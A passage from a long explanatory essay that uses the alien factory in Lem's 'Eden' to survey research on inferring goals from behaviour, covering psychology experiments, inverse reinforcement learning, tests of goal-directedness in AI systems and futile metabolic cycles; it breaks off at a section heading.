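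Thirty-three viewers gave Tim an external goal, which often required something the film didn't show, such as an object to catch or an obstacle to see over. Seven said he was dancing, three that he was exercising, and one that he was performing a ritual. Only two said that he had no intention, and two more that they didn't know. (Some viewers gave several answers, and seven named both a movement-based goal and an external one.)

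Schachner and Carey then showed each viewer one more move and asked if it was what they had expected. Of the 43 viewers who had inferred only a movement-based goal, 36 expected the pattern to continue. Of the 26 who had inferred only an external goal, 15 did, which is no better than chance. So the answers reflected a real difference in how people understood the same film.

The second experiment tested whether people who couldn't think of an intention just described what they had seen, by also asking what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody answered that it was his movements, and 42 out of 60 viewers said that they didn't know or that there was no secret. For half the viewers, Tim followed the same path but was asleep and pushed by a machine. None of those 30 inferred a movement-based goal, compared with 14 out of 30 when he moved by himself. But 27 of the 30 who saw him asleep said that his intention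 was to sleep, so people will apparently name an intention for almost anyone if a researcher asks for one.

The third experiment comes closest to a build-and-destroy cycle, because Tim keeps undoing his own progress. He holds a star and hops towards a box with a star on it. In some versions he then hops away again, making up to five trips in all. The results below are for the 30 viewers of each version who saw the hops as deliberate.

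| What Tim did | Said the movement was the goal | Named an external goal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | 0 | 28 |
| Towards, away | 10 | 12 |
| Towards, away, towards | 12 | 15 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 13 | 16 |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 | 14 |

A single trip back was enough to produce the inference, and further repetition didn't make it reliably more common. Whether Tim ended up where he started also made no clear difference. Schachner and Carey conclude that people draw the inference because the movement is inefficient, rather than because it is repeated or produces no lasting change.

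Still, movement-based goals did not get a majority in any version of the three experiments. When Tim went back and forth, more people named an external goal, and some did so by attributing a more complicated state of mind to him. They said that he was teasing the box, that he was hesitating, or that he wanted people to notice his star.

Schachner and Carey also have an explanation for why people don't infer movement-based goals more readily. Every possible movement fits some movement-based goal, so the general idea predicts nothing in particular. They compare this to a computer that prints either even numbers or powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules fit, but powers of two is the better bet, because a computer that could print any even number would probably have printed something else. A specific external goal has the same advantage whenever it fits. (Mathematical models of goal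 inference make this exact.)

The researchers in these experiments asked about Tim's intention, taking for granted that a figure with eyes and a human name had one. The crew in *Eden* needed to find out whether anything at the factory had intentions at all. Schachner and Carey suggest that a regular pattern can itself be evidence of intention because it seldom happens by accident, and they cite research in which infants expected only living agents to put objects in order. But regular patterns also occur without intention, as in crystals and pendulums.

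### Copying what has no visible use

People also treat an action differently when they can't see what it achieves. Schachner and Carey describe a study by Legare and Whitehouse (2011), in which children copied an adult more exactly when the adult moved an object and put it back than when the object ended up somewhere new. Legare and Whitehouse proposed that an action that changes nothing triggers a "ritual stance", in which people attend closely to how it is done. Schachner and Carey reply that moving something and putting it back is also inefficient, so the children may have decided that the adult's goal was to make those movements. Their experiment with the star supports this, although they asked adults about intentions and did not test copying.

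Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe other explanations of why children copy useless steps. Children may think there is a rule that everyone ought to follow, so leaving out a step would be a mistake. Or they may wrongly assume that every step an adult takes on purpose helps to produce the result, which they could do without any idea of ritual.

Kapitány and Nielsen (2015), in *Adopting the Ritual Stance*, studied how such actions affect people's opinions of the objects involved. In one experiment, 474 adults watched videos of someone handling objects either in an ordinary way or with ritual-like gestures that had no visible effect. They rated the objects from the ritual-like videos as physically unchanged but more special and desirable. An onlooker who sees no use in a procedure may therefore think more highly of it, which is the opposite of how Lem's Engineer reacts.

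### Meant until shown otherwise

The psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that people assume by default that an act is intentional and need extra thought to see it as an accident. In *It's No Accident* (2008), she gave people sentences about acts that could be either deliberate or accidental, such as setting a house on fire. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts intentional. When she asked people to describe such acts in their own words, they leaned towards intention even for typical accidents like breaking a vase. But Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow disputed the bias in *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely than Unintentional Ones* (2012). Rosset's sentences were also all about human beings, who do most things on purpose.

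A well-known proposal says that evolution gave people an over-sensitive agency detector. Stewart Guthrie, an anthropologist, and Justin Barrett, a psychologist, developed versions of it to explain religious belief, and Barrett named it the "hypersensitive agency detection device". The argument depends on some errors being more harmful than others. Suppose running from a rustle in the grass takes one unit of effort, while ignoring a real predator does as much harm as losing a thousand units. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand, so animals that run from the wind hundreds of times can still do better than animals that wait to be sure.

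This explains why an animal should run, but not why it should believe that a predator is there. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) points out that an animal could estimate the danger accurately and still run, because ignoring a real predator is much worse than fleeing from nothing. The argument also explains a brief false alarm better than a belief that lasts after someone has had time to look around. The crew in *Eden* had that time, since they spent parts of two days in the factory and nothing there chased them.

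Experiments have given the detector little support. If it exists to protect people from predators, frightened people should detect more agents that aren't there. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tried to frighten people in several ways, including with a threatening virtual environment, but the threat did not generally have this effect. Expectation seems to matter more. Andersen and colleagues (2019) sent people through a virtual forest and asked them to report any beings they noticed. People who expected to meet someone made more false reports, especially when it was hard to see. This fits a simpler account, in which people interpret unclear evidence according to what they already think is likely.

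### Watching something make and unmake its product

None of these experiments showed people a machine that makes things and melts them down, so applying the results to a build-and-destroy cycle is an inference. The cycle is orderly, which suggests that somebody intends it, and it gets nowhere, which rules out the obvious external goals. Those are the conditions in which many of Schachner and Carey's viewers decided that the activity was the goal. It is a short step from there to calling the cycle a ritual, although only one viewer in 102 used that word for Tim's hopping. (Archaeologists have reached for it more readily.)

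Observers will probably also invent something for the process to act on. A third of the viewers who saw Tim in an empty space gave him an external goal, often by supposing there was an object they couldn't see. The Engineer did much the same when he felt around for a transparent product in the empty section of Lem's factory.

By-products and breakdowns are likely to get less attention than they deserve, because neither has an intention behind it for the observer to find. This might change when observers can see the cause. Viewers stopped treating the sleeping Tim's movements as deliberate once they could see the machine pushing him. People may accept just as easily that a process is broken if they can see the jammed part, but they wouldn't recognise a jammed part in an unfamiliar machine.

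Lem's crew settle on a breakdown as the explanation by the second day, so the habit can be overcome, at least in fiction. But they include an Engineer and a Cyberneticist, who know from their work how machines fail. If expectations matter as much as the virtual forest suggests, an astronomer who has spent years looking for alien technology may be slower to think of a fault.

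## Can a goal be worked out from behaviour alone?

Infants who expect a circle to take the shortest route can infer from a detour that something is probably in its way. Computer scientists have expressed this kind of reasoning mathematically, so they can prove how much an observer with unlimited time to watch could learn about a goal. Most of the results are discouraging. An observer can rule out some goals from behaviour, but only by already assuming a good deal about how the agent chooses and what its options were.

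### From choices to rewards

Inverse planning starts with actions and looks for a goal that would have made them a good plan, the reverse of looking for actions that would achieve a given goal. According to Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018), Baker and colleagues showed in 2009 that a computer can infer people's intentions this way if it treats them as rational planners.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical way to infer a goal from behaviour. It describes the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. A reward function gives each state or action a number, and a discount factor just below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning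 starts with a reward function and searches for the optimal policy, while the inverse version starts with a policy and searches for reward functions that would make it optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the basic theory in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested, among other uses, applying it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

They also found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give Ng and Russell's condition for a reward function to fit:

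(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward for each state, and γ is the discount factor. P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and Pₐ contains the probabilities if the agent took action a instead. The expression (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of being in each state, so the condition means that no other action would lead anywhere better. If every reward is zero, the left side is also zero, and the condition holds for any policy in any environment. No action can be a mistake for an agent that cares about nothing, because it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

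Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb and adds no evidence. Ramachandran and Amir instead calculate how probable each reward function is by combining the behaviour with prior knowledge, but someone watching an alien factory has very little prior knowledge.

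### A machine with two states

A much simpler version of the factory in *Eden* would be a machine with two states, "scrap" and "parts". At each step it can stay in its current state or switch to the other, and it always switches.

Suppose the machine is a rational agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the parts state, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it starts with parts and stays there, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, for a total of 10. If it alternates, it gets nothing on every second step and collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, for a total of only about 5.26. A rational agent with this goal would keep its parts, so the behaviour rules the goal out. The same calculation rules out the goal of holding scrap. If either state were even slightly better than the other, a rational agent that had reached it would stay. Among reward functions that depend only on the state, the observed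 behaviour therefore fits only those that make scrap and parts equally good.

This is a real result. When Lem's Engineer went looking for a store of finished goods, he was assuming that the goal was a state of affairs, and the loop counts against that if the factory is rational and able to stop. But at least three explanations remain:

- The machine is a rational agent that gets a reward of 1 each time it switches.
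- It is a perfectly perverse agent that loses 1 each time it switches, and it always chooses the worst option available.
- It follows a fixed rule, "switch", and has no goal.

Even the rational explanation allows several goals. The machine might get a reward only for melting parts, and make them just to have something to melt. Making parts could even have a negative reward. If the machine loses 0.5 whenever it makes parts and gains 1 whenever it melts them, carrying on from the scrap state is worth about 2.1, while stopping is worth nothing.

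The calculations also assume that the observer knows what else the machine could have done. If a conveyor has no brake, staying was not an option, so the alternation is no evidence of what the machine would prefer. Lem's crew did not know whether the factory could stop, or what its controls "believed", if anything. A machine that wanted parts might still melt them if it wrongly believed that parts left standing would wreck the plant.

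### A goal and a way of missing it

The machine might also want parts but be bad at getting them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what an observer can learn without knowing how rational the agent is. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's competence and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

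Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer a perfect description of the environment and full knowledge of what the agent would do in every state, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. A machine whose reward function favours parts, but whose planner always outputs "switch", would behave exactly like the one in the example.

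That planner sounds like a cheat, and scientists usually get rid of cheats by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by running one on the other, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanations that survived for the two-state machine are all about as simple as that, and they have counterparts for any behaviour:

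- The agent gets a reward for doing whatever the policy says, and does it.
- The agent loses something by doing whatever the policy says, and does it because it always picks the worst option.
- The agent does what the policy says regardless of any reward.

These explanations are therefore among the simplest for human behaviour too. A sensible account of a person's real desires and weaknesses is probably longer. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

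The perverse explanation is especially hard to rule out. If someone reverses the sign of every reward and also makes the planner aim for the lowest total instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a set of preferences from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss some weak points in the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of a person is one character long. They exclude such languages by requiring a few basic operations to be short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Their claim that sensible accounts are longer is also a conjecture, supported by examples. Even without that claim, an observer at an alien factory would struggle to identify its goal if several incompatible explanations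 were about equally simple.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, describes two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions, so a physicist could use either. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the two-state machine could use either explanation of its behaviour. But someone who wants to help the machine needs to know which explanation is true, because a faster melter would help it if it is rational and harm it if it is perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and makes the harm at least half as great as the worst possible.

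### Adding assumptions

People work out one another's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is possible because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that an agent is rational apart from random slips, so that it takes better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption excludes the perfectly perverse agent and works well for somebody who occasionally takes a wrong turning. It works badly when mistakes follow a pattern, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time appears to want the result. An observer who allows only for random slips would therefore mistake the effect of a jammed gate at the factory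 for evidence of a wish to melt things.

Other researchers have assumed particular biases. Evans and colleagues, for example, wrote programs that estimate both a person's preferences and how shortsighted their planning is. This is reasonable for people, since psychologists have plenty of other evidence that people are shortsighted. There is no such evidence about the biases of an alien factory's builders or its machinery. Assuming they have human biases would be anthropomorphic, but assuming perfect rationality might well be worse.

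### Watching somewhere else

Amin and Singh show that an observer can learn more about an agent's goal by changing its environment. For example, a psychologist can rearrange a mouse's maze, and an engineer can ask a driver to cross different kinds of ground. Two reward functions that both explain an agent's behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely change how actions lead from state to state can recover the reward function almost completely, in surprisingly few experiments.

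"Almost" covers two exceptions. The experimenter can't discover the units or starting point of the scale, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are indistinguishable from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This is harmless, like not knowing whether somebody counts their money in dollars or cents. The experimenter also can't rule out a reward of zero for everything, because an indifferent agent might happen to behave like an agent with any other goal. Amin and Singh therefore let their method give any answer when the agent is indifferent. This hardly matters to a biologist studying mice, but the crew at Lem's factory want to know whether the machinery cares about anything, and it is one of their most important questions.

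The proof also requires the agent to behave optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the agent's rationality is in doubt, watching it do more tasks won't necessarily help.

Observing a machine in a new environment can rule out some explanations of its behaviour but not others. Suppose the two-state machine's melter is jammed and there is a spare further along. A machine with a simple rule would go on pushing parts into the blocked melter, while a rational agent rewarded for completed melts would use the spare. If the machine uses the spare, that rules out the simple rule, but not a longer rule that mentions the spare. A perverse agent, which chooses whatever is worst for itself, would also use the spare if it lost something with every completed melt. It would act the same way as the rational agent in any plant, so no rearrangement of the plant could tell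 them apart.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* leaves aside whether a system really has a goal. Orseau and colleagues ask whether an observer can describe what it does better as the pursuit of a goal or as a mechanical response to its inputs. Their inspiration is Dennett's intentional stance, and they turn his comparison into a calculation:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The observer lists some possible agents and some possible devices. A is the average probability that an agent on the list would have behaved in the observed way, with each agent weighted by how plausible it was at the start. D is the same average for the devices. The formula is Bayes' rule for an observer who initially considers agents and devices equally likely.

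A falling stone counts as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally short. A program that plays the board game Go well is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its many numerical settings.

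Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its last move, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. Each agent tries to reach one of the balloons and sometimes takes a wrong step.

| What the triangle did | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
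| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 0.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The rounding hides large differences. The odds were over 200 million to one for a device when the triangle ran in circles, but only about 900 to one for an agent when it went straight to a balloon. The slow route still counted as an agent's because the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple reaction would have led there.

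When the triangle changed goals, the result depended on whether the observer allowed for such changes. The agent explanation fitted much better if agents could change goals, but the device explanation fitted better if they had to stick to one. The formula gave the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither kind of description predicted the path well. This can happen because the formula only compares the two kinds of description and doesn't show when both are poor.

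The choice of lists therefore matters a great deal for a build-and-destroy cycle. The two-state machine is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose an observer sees it make 20 switches. The devices on the observer's list respond only to the current state, and the agents want to hold either parts or scrap. The formulas used by Orseau and colleagues then give odds of about 32,000 to one in favour of a device. The same 20 switches give different results with other lists. Adding a third possible goal, switching for its own sake, raises the probability of an agent to about 66%, and then replacing the devices with even simpler ones that ignore the current state lowers it to 25%.

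Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows. In principle, an observer could avoid choosing a list of devices by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. But one of those programs is a general recipe for turning a goal into behaviour. Any agent can then be listed as a device made up of that recipe and a goal, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues mention a version that also takes running time into account, which greatly reduces this problem.

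### Optimal for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, doubt that agents' behaviour has any special features to look for. They describe a system only by its inputs and outputs and ask which combinations of a goal and a believed environment would make its behaviour optimal. The believed environment needn't resemble the real one.

McGregor and colleagues prove that any behaviour without a random element is the uniquely best behaviour for some combination of beliefs and goals. The proof is simple. Whatever the system does, we can suppose it believes that the smallest departure from that behaviour would permanently rule out success. By this reasoning, even a clock can be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes it must tick to succeed. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and mention the approach of Orseau and colleagues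 as one that has to overcome it. In the more technical *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say that their work calls into question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents this way, even in principle.

The theorem does not rule out inferring goals from behaviour. Orseau and colleagues never claimed that only agents behave optimally for some goal. Their method favours goals that make the behaviour easy to predict, and a belief that the system must do exactly what it does takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself. McGregor and colleagues agree that such a belief will rarely, if ever, be a useful explanation. Their theory cannot yet rank explanations, and they suspect that doing so will depend on the limits of what real agents can remember and compute. The theorem does show that finding some goal that fits is worthless as evidence. An observer needs a goal that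 fits better than a purely mechanical description, and has to defend the standard used to judge which is better.

Their theory also suggests how a build-and-destroy cycle could be rational. They define success as something that has to happen at least once, and the agent may not be able to tell when it has happened. Such an agent should always act as if it hasn't succeeded yet, because if it has, nothing it does now makes any difference. For example, a factory might have to make one perfect part, with enough material for only one part at a time and no way to inspect its work. Its best plan is to keep making parts and melting them down, even if the first one was perfect.

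### Tests on AI systems

Researchers who worry that AI systems might pursue unintended goals have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, divide these attempts into tests of behaviour and tests of a system's internal states. They argue that neither kind measures anything objective.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main behavioural example is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that an observer can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze scores highly for wanting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score. Rajcic and Søgaard then consider the same maze without cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so the test can't distinguish a hungry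 mouse that is searching from one that is just wandering. They concede that some of these problems are technical and researchers could fix them. Everitt and colleagues, for example, first measure what an AI system can do, and then how much of that ability it uses on a task.

Rajcic and Søgaard think it is harder to say exactly which goal is being measured. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More experiments could separate these goals, but there would always be finer distinctions left to test. Adding a second mouse makes the goal even harder to identify, because each mouse may be reacting to what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. The machines in Lem's disc department would present the same problem.

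Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system. That seems right, but it doesn't make the score arbitrary. How well a map fits a coastline also depends on the map, yet some maps are more accurate than others. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them, but they would prefer to watch systems act in realistic simulations without first deciding what the goals are.

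### Looking inside

If behaviour fits so many possible goals, it seems sensible to look inside the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how this can help. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls rather than folding. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, believe his confidence, and want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are opposites, but both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or when they are bad.

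This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "probability of winning" might contain something else, and the parts of a brain have no names. Someone studying an alien's controls would have to work out what each signal stands for, presumably by watching when it changes, and would need some of the same assumptions to do so.

Knowing a machine's internal states narrows down what its goal could be. Biehl and Virgo require an interpretation of those states to stay consistent over time. If an observer interprets one state as a certain belief, and the machine then receives some information, its next state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule would produce. The machine must also do what is best according to those beliefs and its supposed goal. Many interpretations would fail this test, but more than one may pass, and one that passes may still be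 wrong about the outside world. The test also requires complete knowledge of how the machine's states change, which Biehl and Virgo call a strong assumption.

Attempts to find goals inside artificial neural networks have had mixed results. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) calls a policy goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from optimising some randomly chosen reward function than from choosing actions at random. In artificial worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed put, which more goal-directed policies did less. A machine that switches between scrap and parts never stays put, so it would look purposeful by this clue alone.

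Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model Llama 2. Some copies learned from feedback on every word or word fragment in a text, and others from feedback on only one or ten of them. They treated learning from sparser feedback as similar to pursuing a distant goal. They then trained a classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could correctly order models trained on a different set of maths problems. They describe the results as preliminary. The classifier shows that a style of training leaves detectable traces, but detecting a goal would be much harder, and identifying that goal harder still.

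Rajcic and Søgaard tried something similar and failed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from a network's numerical settings which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can carry out the same task in so many different ways that they share no common sign of it, but they admit that the classifiers may have been unsuitable. The experiment also used toy tasks and examined the networks' fixed settings, whereas Xu and Rivera examined networks' activity, so this one failure can't show that goals leave no trace.

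They have a better argument, which uses the example of a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese, but it reliably finds cheese, so an observer would naturally say it is looking for cheese. To know what the mouse is looking for, the observer also needs to know what is yellow in its surroundings. Similarly, the controls of Lem's factory might contain a pattern for a part but no trace of the bodies or machines it was meant to fit.

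If opening the two-state machine revealed only a wheel that flips a lever at every turn, it would make little sense to keep talking about rewards. But if there were a circuit that scores each option and chooses the lowest score, the machine could be either the perfectly perverse agent or an ordinary rational one whose designer gave worse options higher scores. The circuit alone doesn't show whether a high score is good or bad for the machine.

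## When is it useful to build something and destroy it again?

Seen from outside, a cycle of building and destroying is consistent with many goals or with none. Living cells run many such cycles, and biologists can take the machinery apart, remove a piece and see what goes wrong, which Lem's crew couldn't do. Some of the cycles are useful even though they leave no product. Others probably have no use, and experts still disagree about several.

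### A cycle called futile

Cells break sugar down for energy, and some can also build it from smaller molecules. The two routes share most of their steps, but at a few points they use different enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions). At one of these points, phosphofructokinase adds a second phosphate group to a sugar called fructose 6-phosphate. The phosphate comes from ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Another enzyme, fructose bisphosphatase, removes the phosphate but doesn't return it to the ATP. If both enzymes work at once, each round leaves the sugar unchanged and turns the energy of one ATP into heat.

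Biochemists call a process that builds something and destroys it again a futile cycle. *Loss of UCP1 function augments recruitment of futile lipid cycling for thermogenesis* says the name arose because splitting ATP just to make heat didn't look like a good idea. According to *Exploring the Frontiers of Cell Temperature Measurement and Thermogenesis*, biologists at first presumed that such cycles were an aberration. Like Lem's Engineer, they inferred that the process had no purpose because they saw no product.

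Cells often limit these cycles. *Controlled burn*, a review of how bacteria spend surplus energy, describes one control in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. ATP inhibits one of the bacterium's two versions of phosphofructokinase, and a build-up of fructose 6-phosphate lifts the inhibition. A similar cycle can occur in the liver, where one enzyme adds a phosphate to glucose and another removes the phosphate. *ATP-consuming futile cycles as energy dissipating mechanisms to counteract obesity* explains that during a fast, when the liver is making glucose for the rest of the body, a regulatory protein inactivates the first enzyme and holds it in the cell's nucleus. These controls suggest that unlimited cycling would be harmful, but they don't show that the remaining cycling is useful.

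Sometimes a cycle looks futile only because of where the observer draws its boundary. In the Cori cycle, a hard-working muscle turns glucose into lactate and gains two ATP. The liver then uses six ATP to turn the lactate back into glucose. The body loses four ATP in every round, and the obesity paper calls the cycle futile for that reason. But the muscle gets its energy quickly, even when it is short of oxygen, and an observer who looked only at the total for the whole body would miss this benefit.

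### Keeping warm

Heat is the obvious candidate for a futile cycle's function, because every such cycle gives it off. A bumblebee can't take off in cold weather until its flight muscles have warmed up. In the 1970s, biochemists noticed that these muscles contain an unusual form of the enzyme fructose bisphosphatase. In other tissues, a molecule that builds up when energy runs low shuts this enzyme down, but the molecule has no effect on the bumblebee's version. The biochemists proposed that this enzyme and the enzyme that opposes it run at the same time in a resting bee, and the bumblebee became a textbook example of a futile cycle that makes heat.

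The cycle probably supplies too little heat to explain how bumblebees warm up before take-off. *Mitochondrial glycerol 3-phosphate facilitates bumblebee pre-flight thermogenesis* cites estimates, based on the enzymes' maximum possible speed, that it probably supplies less than 7% of the heat needed. The usual explanation today is that the bees shiver. *Metabolic Rates Related to Muscle Activity in Bumblebees* reports that oxygen use rises in step with the electrical signals in the flight muscles, and that the bees use about as much oxygen per signal in warm-up as in flight. If a separate chemical process produced most of the heat, oxygen use per signal ought to be higher during warm-up.

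The flight muscles can't produce enough heat by shivering below 25°C, and they stop contracting below 15°C. The paper on glycerol 3-phosphate proposes that the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that burn fuel, help to supply the missing heat.

The dispute over creatine is more evenly balanced. Mammals make heat in brown fat and in beige fat, which develops within white fat in the cold. The best-known source of this heat is the protein UCP1, which lets mitochondria burn fuel without making ATP. Some researchers think a creatine cycle is a second source. In their model, the enzyme creatine kinase B moves a phosphate from ATP to creatine, the enzyme TNAP removes it, and the cycle repeats.

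At least one of the model's predictions has proved correct. The model required an enzyme that removes phosphate in the mitochondria of heat-producing fat, and researchers who looked for one found TNAP, according to *Promoting metabolic inefficiency for metabolic disease*. On a high-fat diet, mice that lack either enzyme gain more weight than their littermates. Mice normally burn more energy in response to noradrenaline, a hormone the body releases in the cold. *Cross-Talk Between Signaling and Transcriptional Networks Regulating Thermogenesis* reports that this increase is about 40% smaller when one of the enzymes is missing.

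The chemistry also provides evidence. *Creatine kinase B mediates UCP1-independent beige fat thermogenesis* points out that in most cells creatine and ATP exchange phosphates one for one. In mitochondria from beige fat, adding creatine seems to use up more ATP than this ratio predicts, as would happen if something kept removing the phosphate from the creatine.

The critics have reasonable objections. Creatine kinase exists in many tissues, where it mainly stores energy for moments of high demand, and *Evolution of Adaptive Non-Shivering Thermogenesis in Mammals* says the evidence for a special heating role in fat comes largely from genetically modified mice. *Mitochondrial uncoupling, energy substrate utilization, and brown adipose tissue as therapeutic targets* adds that the effects in mitochondria are short-lived, that TNAP may not be specific to this cycle, and that brown fat has little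 activity in the enzyme that makes ATP, which the proposed heating cycle needs. But the same review reports that fat cells without UCP1 or creatine kinase B regained the cycle when researchers restored the kinase. The cycle probably exists in mouse fat, but nobody has settled how much it helps keep a normal animal warm.

The blue marlin is a clearer case. It has a heater organ near its brain and eyes, made of modified muscle that has lost most of its ability to contract. Calcium leaks out of a store inside the cells, and pumps driven by ATP put it back. This cycle produces heat, and it is hard to see what other purpose the organ could have.

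### A more sensitive control

The other proposed function is control. Suppose the forward enzyme converts ten units of a substance per minute and the reverse enzyme converts nine of them back, so the net flow is one. If the forward flow rises by 10%, the net flow doubles.

| | Forward | Reverse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cycle, at the start | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Forward flow up 10% | 11 | 9 | 2 |
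| Forward flow down 10% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Forward flow down 20% | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Without a cycle, at the start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forward flow up 10% | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

In general, a small percentage change in the forward flow F changes the net flow by a percentage F/(F − R) times as large, where R is the reverse flow. Here the factor is ten. A cell with such a cycle could switch a pathway on, off or into reverse with a fairly weak signal, but it would use energy on every step and undo nine out of ten of them.

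Newsholme and Crabtree (1976), in *Substrate cycles in metabolic regulation and in heat generation*, explained what governs this amplification. They started from reactions near equilibrium, in which the forward and reverse flows already almost cancel. By then, isotope experiments, which follow labelled atoms through a reaction, had shown that substances in living tissue do cycle in this way.

The arithmetic is certain, but its importance to cells is less certain. The calculation holds the reverse flow at nine, but a build-up of product will usually speed up the reverse reaction and cancel some of the gain. The cycle also amplifies random fluctuations, so a 10% dip in the forward flow would stop the pathway. To show that a particular cycle's function is to provide sensitivity, somebody would have to show that the cell controls the pathway worse without it, which is much harder than showing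 that both enzymes are active.

### Destroying proteins to respond faster

Cells also make proteins and break them down again, often long before they wear out. The simplest description of this is

dP/dt = β − δP

P is the number of copies of a protein in the cell, β is the number the cell makes per minute, and δ is the fraction it destroys per minute. P settles at β/δ, where production and destruction balance.

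If the cell changes its production rate, the number of copies moves towards a new level, and the remaining gap shrinks by the fraction δ every minute. Half the gap closes after ln 2/δ minutes, which is the protein's half-life. This time doesn't depend on the production rate, so making a protein faster raises the level it will reach, but only destroying it faster gets it there sooner.

Two proteins can each settle at 1,000 copies even if one has a half-life of 20 minutes and the other 20 hours. The cell has to make about 35 copies of the first every minute and about 35 copies of the second every hour, so the first takes 60 times the production for the same number of molecules. In return, the first protein gets halfway to a new level in 20 minutes and 90% of the way in a little over an hour. The second takes almost three days to get 90% of the way.

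One example is p53, a protein that can stop a damaged cell from dividing. In healthy cells its half-life is often around 20 minutes, so the cell keeps making and destroying it while the level stays low. When something damages the cell's DNA, the destruction slows and p53 builds up. With the numbers above, the level would double in 29 minutes if destruction stopped completely, without any increase in production. For the long-lived protein, doubling would take 29 hours.

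A cell could also change a protein's level quickly without constantly destroying the protein. It could make a large burst and then cut back, or start destroying the protein only when the level needs to fall. Breakdown also removes damaged proteins, so a short half-life doesn't prove that speed is the reason for the breakdown. But many short-lived proteins are regulators whose levels have to change quickly, which fits the speed explanation well.

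Someone who could see the individual molecules in a healthy cell would find a factory that scraps its entire output, although a count of the copies would show no change. Lem's factory could in principle be kept ready in the same way, with production running so that somebody could divert the objects at short notice. That would require some way to stop the melting, and the crew never saw one.

### Growing, missing and trying again

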